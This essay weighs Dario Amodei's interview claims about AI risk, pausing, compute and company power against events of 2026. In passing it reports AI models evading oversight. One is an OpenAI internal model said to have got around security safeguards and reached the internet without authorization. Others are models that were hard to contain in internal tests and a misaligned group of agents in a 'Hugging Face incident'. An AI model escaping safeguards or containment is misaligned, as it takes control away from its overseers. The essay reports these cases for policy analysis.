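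METR's range for Anthropic's recent speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times, includes values below and above that threshold. The comparison is rough because METR measured progress on a different scale and Anthropic's baseline is the fastest progress it has seen over at least three model generations. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective.

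### Why build what you fear

Klein asked how a company that expects such dangers can justify building the models. Amodei argued that safety research needs powerful models, that less careful developers would build them anyway, and that good rules spread once most companies follow them.

Safety researchers did need powerful models in 2023. Amodei has since argued that models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" for such research. If he is right, researchers have plenty to study without a more powerful model. They also need access to a strong model more than they need to build one. Apollo Research, for example, tested its deception probe on Llama 3.3, which Meta had released.

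It was also reasonable to believe that others would go ahead without Anthropic, since several companies were already training frontier models. But Anthropic's success affects how fast those companies move. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", though he thinks the leading company has the most power to raise standards. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race.

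The idea that rules spread has held up best. Amodei told Klein that once most companies follow a practice, governments can require it, confident that it will not kill the industry. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Amodei also describes a less formal route, in which he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies often become more interested in the practice. He calls this process a "race to the top". Most of what has spread so far, however, is the practice of publishing a framework, which costs a company much less than holding back a model.

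Klein objected that the argument always gives a reason to continue. A company builds models to make them safe, other companies do the same, and soon they are racing one another. Countries then race too, and national security officials tell members of Congress who worry about safety that America cannot fall behind.

This objection concerns the argument's logic as well as the motives of the people making it. If anything, the claim that someone worse would build the model gets stronger as models become more dangerous, because it matters more who builds them. If five companies each add two percentage points to the chance of a disaster, each can truthfully say that stopping alone would leave eight of the ten points. All five could therefore continue for the same reason, although all of them would be safer if they stopped together.

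Amodei said that Klein's points and his own were all true at once, and that he did not have the answer.

### A coalition for holding back

Amodei saw the policy as a way to make stopping together possible, by building a coalition to do something "that goes against economic pressures". He thought a demonstration of danger might persuade a trillion-dollar company or a general to give up an advantage, but a warning about an exponential curve never would. If researchers showed in 2025 that a model could help people make bioweapons, he argued, most people would not want it released, and governments and companies could agree on a narrow restriction tied to that danger. If the dangers proved not to be real, development could continue.

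Klein noted that Amodei's examples of industry yielding to the state were the two world wars. Covid also led governments to do things no one had expected, and all three events killed millions. Amodei hoped someone would demonstrate the danger convincingly before anything bad happened, so that "we learn bloodlessly".

Amodei thought it was "probably feasible" for a coalition to stop for a year in 2027. He thought stopping for ten years would be very hard, because other countries would build the models, people would break the law and the economic pressure would be immense.

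The plan depends on tests that give a clear answer, but Anthropic says its tests did not. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. The company supported a long trial involving real laboratory work, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. Anthropic concluded that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for joint action. Meanwhile, governments had moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness and economic growth.

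### The promise Anthropic dropped

In February 2026 Anthropic responded to these problems by rewriting the policy. Version 3.0 no longer commits the company to pausing on its own whenever its safeguards are inadequate. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company also publishes safety goals and publicly grades its progress on them, but does not treat them as firm commitments. Every three to six months, it publishes a report on the risks of its models.

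Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It also expected the next set of safeguards to be much harder than the last. It could manage the ASL-3 protections, but the strongest security standard described by the research organization RAND is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose. Being open about the change was better.

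Still, the history supports Klein, who had told Amodei he was sceptical of promises to stop later, when even more money and power would be at stake. Anthropic adopted ASL-3 safeguards despite uncertain tests because it could do so at reasonable cost. At the next level, the same caution might have required a long pause, and Anthropic changed the commitment before reaching that point.

It still promises to delay under some conditions. The first two rows below apply to models that cross the automated research threshold.

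| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead over every competitor | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| All competitors at the frontier can show strong safety measures | To delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
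| It is in a close race with a careless competitor | No specific promise |

Klein's question was about the last row. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the policy does not cover, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to do so. This describes what the company may do, and outsiders cannot hold it to a pause. If Anthropic believes industry-wide risk is high and it justifies continuing largely by comparing itself with rivals, it must at least explain the comparison and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

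*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes a position between the company's defenders and its critics. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with bold stands and a relatively strong safety culture, but argues that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". He thinks whether Anthropic's approach is good enough depends on how hard the problem is. By his account, Anthropic is in a good position if careful work with current methods can solve it, but otherwise things look grim for everyone.

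### The slowdown of 2026

The search for a coalition resumed in June 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, called for a way for leading developers and governments to slow or temporarily pause frontier development together (Quartz, 2026). The leading companies would all have to take part and be able to prove they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, doubted that the call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to keep going "full speed ahead".

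By September, Amodei was calling for a slowdown himself. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, broadcast on 13 September, he called the exponential rate of AI development a "warning sign" and said, "We need to slow down." His essay that month gave two reasons: AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He believed even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well.

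He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and the United States would seek coordination with China. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and has since begun working with outside evaluators. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, responded favourably to the proposal.

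This is close to what Amodei had hoped for in 2024. A specific danger became visible, nobody was hurt, and rivals began to discuss restraint. But it took an accident to bring this about, after Anthropic's thresholds had failed to do so for years. Anthropic's assessments had been reassuring, too. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the expected harm from known misalignment was low.

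Competition law is another obstacle to an agreement. It generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, and a joint slowdown can look like that. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September, the Associated Press reported, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The suit gives companies a reason to be wary of making such an agreement without the government's help, though it does not show that one existed.

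Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. The story cited more than two dozen sources and described models that had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

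Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after its announcement, so investors did not punish this delay. But six weeks is a small part of the year or two that Amodei wanted, and a longer pause would test investors more.

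After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. If a new generation arrives every four to eight months, as he estimated in 2024, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 6% to 12%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by at most 25% to 75%. The increases would be smaller if researchers could do other useful work in the meantime.

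Amodei still rejects a full stop. In 2024 he thought a one-year stop in 2027 was probably feasible. But a month before 2027 began, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

Some critics think that point is near or has passed. On the day of Anthropic's stock market debut in November, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, calling for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months. Karpf instead questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, an objection that would apply even if Amodei is sincere.

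Amodei's proposals for legislation partly answer that objection because they include mandatory testing by government agencies or government-licensed organizations. He also wants federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states can exceed. A draft bill from Anthropic that leaked in October would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz doubted it was better than passing nothing. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei's November proposals would go beyond testing and block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. Such a law could bind Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023 but dropped it in February 2026 because the promise could not bind them.

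## Compute and the power of private companies

A law of that kind would apply to few companies, because few can afford to train a frontier model. In the interview, Amodei said that existing models cost $100 million and that those then in training, due in late 2024 or early 2025, would cost closer to $1 billion. He forecast that the cost would reach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026.

### One training run and the whole budget

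Amodei's forecast looks much too high for a single training run. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, cost about $490 million to train. A year later, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, around the time Amodei expected models to cost nearly $1 billion. Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that the model had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a note by Mollick that Willison (2025) quotes on his blog. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch's estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the cost of the most expensive run has grown about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. Amodei's forecast implied growth of 50 to 100 times from 2024.

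Developers rarely publish these costs, so a more expensive training run may have gone unreported. Amodei stood by the forecast on another podcast in 2024, saying costs would reach $10 billion and then $100 billion over "2025, 2026, maybe 2027", ITPro reports.

The forecast is more accurate as an estimate of what a company spends on developing its models. Before the final run, which produces the model that customers use, researchers test ideas at smaller scales, generate training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about 10% went on the final runs for all the models it released.

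Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Final runs took 10% of such spending at OpenAI and, Denain and Wu found, 23% at the Chinese company MiniMax. If Anthropic's share was in that range, its final runs cost roughly $1 billion to $2 billion. Its total compute bill, including the cost of serving customers, rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

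### Who can pay

Klein concluded that the cost of building large models would shut out everyone except giant corporations, companies attached to them and perhaps governments. Amazon was paying for much of Anthropic's work, and Microsoft for much of OpenAI's. Amodei largely agreed, because anyone who wants to build a large model has to finance it somehow. But he expected open-source developers to keep improving small models, and he said startups could adapt large models without training their own.

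He left out the stock market, from which Anthropic raised about $81 billion in November 2026. He also underestimated the exception he made. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Companies that follow the leaders can also skip much of the research. Denain and Wu estimate that a year of research compute cost the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai $141 million and $216 million respectively, each less than 5% of OpenAI's figure. Followers learn what works from publications, rumours and the leading models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose.

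Most companies cannot afford to build frontier models, but they can match what such models could do a year or two earlier. Any arrangement between governments and the few richest developers would therefore delay the spread of new capabilities without giving lasting control over them.

### Chips, energy and Taiwan

Amodei had secured enough compute for 2024 and probably for 2025. He thought that from 2026 to 2028 demand would strain the semiconductor industry and there would be "a big supply crunch" in data centres, chips and power.

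The compute shortage came when expected. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion that year and still not meet demand. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that the supply of AI output was growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold, though the two are hard to compare directly.

The compute shortage raised Anthropic's costs. In its filing of 2 November, the company told investors that compute bought at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than compute under long contracts. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts these purchases at $5.0 billion in the third quarter, about half the total bill. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) describes them as the main reason that an operating profit of $974 million became a loss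 of $567 million. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that compute took 58% of revenue that quarter. It had taken about 48% in the previous quarter.

To secure future supply, Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. It must pay for much of this whether or not it needs the capacity, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. Amodei had warned in February that even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company, according to Fortune (2026).

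Anthropic's suppliers also have power over it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell it compute, invest in it, buy its models and compete with it (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). SpaceX, which also develops rival models, can stop supplying Anthropic on 90 days' notice.

Klein objected, partly on moral grounds, that the world already uses more energy than it safely can and that AI adds a large new demand in return for benefits that may never come. Amodei replied that whether the energy use is justified depends on what people use the models for. He thought Bitcoin had used energy to create nothing useful, whereas AI might do a computing job more efficiently, save someone a drive to the office, or eventually help with solar power or nuclear fusion. He admitted that nobody had measured the balance well. His "boring short-term answer" was to buy carbon offsets.

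AI's energy use is easier to measure than its savings. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours, about what 30,000 American homes use in a year, and that most of the power came from gas turbines. A one-gigawatt data centre running at full power would use 28 times as much every year. Some of Anthropic's power deals last 20 years, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. Amodei was right that some of the benefits are already here, but the emissions still come first, as Klein said, because the turbines that powered Grok 4's training burned their gas before anyone could use the model.

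Klein also asked what would happen if a conflict between China and Taiwan cut off the factories that make many of the chips. Amodei thought this might become "the greatest geopolitical issue of our time", but said that decisions about defending Taiwan were far beyond his role. He hoped that the United States and allied democracies would hold the most chips, because AI combined with authoritarian government frightened him. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports research suggesting that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply. Stewart also cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, so restricting where chips are sold does not fully control where they end up.

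### Chastity, but not yet

Amodei said that if A.I. continued on its exponential trend, the leading companies could have more power than social media companies, "maybe by a lot". That might be fine for now, but he thought it would ultimately be undemocratic for private actors to hold so much power. When people asked what he would do with AGI after building it, he wanted to reply, "who do you think you're talking to? Like a king?" He thought the government's role would become a serious question at around ASL-4, when models might strengthen a state's military or come close to surviving on their own.

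Klein had heard something similar from most of the other companies' leaders. It reminded him of Augustine's prayer for chastity, "but not yet". He argued that by the time a company had too much power, it would also have more money, more customers depending on it and a more famous founder. Amazon had just put $2.75 billion into Anthropic and would not want anyone to nationalize the investment. Klein knew of no case in which private companies had built something so powerful and handed it to the public at its peak.

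Klein's best evidence was OpenAI, whose unusual board was supposed to be able to overrule the business. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within days. Klein had spoken to people on both sides and was convinced that the dispute was not about AI safety. He still concluded from it that a board with the power to stop a company might be unable to use that power.

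Amodei accepted that Klein was right to be sceptical, but suspected that companies could hand over the most dangerous capabilities "without fully turning off the commercial tap". He cited industry's obedience to the state in the world wars as a precedent, which did not reassure Klein.

Amodei's compromise is also hard to carry out. A model that can find flaws in a program can help people repair it or break into it, so a company can't simply separate the dangerous ability from the useful one. It can instead hand over control of who uses the model, or share what the model has found.

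A government might avoid some of this dependence by building its own models. Klein asked whether regulators would need to build their own to understand the technology, and whether the state might want models for public purposes that companies would not allow. Amodei expected some governments to try, but said it would be difficult to spend perhaps $100 billion under government hiring rules. He was more confident that governments should use and adapt private models. That would teach officials about the technology but leave them dependent on the companies' terms.

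### Who has decided since

Anthropic addresses the problem of investors through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its IPO prospectus, explains that the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. A single special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Anthropic went public on 19 November and its value reached roughly $1.75 trillion that day, but because of this voting structure, its new shareholders cannot outvote the founders.

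However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it takes over only once enough founders have left. Anthropic has protected itself from the investors Klein worried about, but not from a popular leader with a loyal staff, the combination that defeated OpenAI's board. It has also left much of the power with Amodei and his co-founders, though he is uncomfortable holding it.

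A 2026 dispute with the Pentagon tested a different part of the argument. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Officials then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ended its contracts with the company. Particle News reported that Anthropic was fighting these actions in court.

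Anthropic refused to allow certain uses of its model. The government responded with a punishment that judges could overrule, rather than taking over the model. Klein had expected money to stop companies from giving up power, but Anthropic gave up government business to keep control. The refusal may well have protected citizens from the state. Still, a private company set the limit, and Amodei's principle gives no clear guidance when the elected government is the one asking for more power.

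In April 2026 Anthropic came closer to holding back a dangerous capability. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find software flaws on its own, and Anthropic gave it to selected partners so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. No regulator had to approve Anthropic's choice of partners. They included Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft, which are also investors in Anthropic.

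Pouladian (2026) argues in *The Compute Confession* that the real reason for the limited release was a shortage of hardware to run the model. Both explanations could be true, and an outsider could not easily tell them apart. This is a weakness of leaving the decision to a company, because caution and commercial convenience can lead to the same choice.

Amodei's principle would give elected governments the final say over AI, but the bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress gave them only weak power to use it. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. According to The Next Web, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would therefore have decided whether to release a model unless a judge overruled them. Evaluators would not have needed a licence. Klein has argued that the burden of proof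 should fall on companies instead. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that the state should tell companies what they must achieve before they can release a product. Congress can ignore or rewrite Anthropic's draft, and Amodei's proposals in November were stricter.

The best evidence for Amodei came in December. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had told the US government first, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They had shared a dangerous discovery with the state without needing a war to prompt them and without shutting down their businesses.

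But the two companies decided what to disclose and when, and the government learned of the weaknesses because they chose to tell it. That is far less public control than Amodei said he wanted. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked the companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, but their statement did not announce a pause.

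### What companies owe to writers

Klein also asked what AI companies owe the people whose work trained their models. He told Amodei that Claude could imitate his writing quite well, but "you haven't sent me a check on that." He also worried about AI search, which gives readers an answer without sending them to the website it came from. If journalism stopped paying, AI companies would eventually lose a source of reliable new information.

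Amodei agreed that models should not reproduce copyrighted work word for word. But he compared training to the way a person learns from experience, and expected the courts to treat it as fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. For search, he suggested that users could pay a fee, with some of the money going to the creators. He thought AI would cause a much larger economic disruption whatever the courts decided, and mentioned a guaranteed basic income as the simplest response.

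The courts have partly supported Amodei's legal prediction. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies on fair use, although one warned that copying works to train AI would often be illegal. On 29 September 2026 an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used Westlaw's case summaries to train a competing legal search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use remains unsettled, as The Rio Times explains in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

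Anthropic eventually agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors, which received final approval in July 2026. That equals about eight days of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. The claims concerned books that Anthropic had taken from pirate libraries, so the settlement gives nothing to writers whose articles it copied from the open web.
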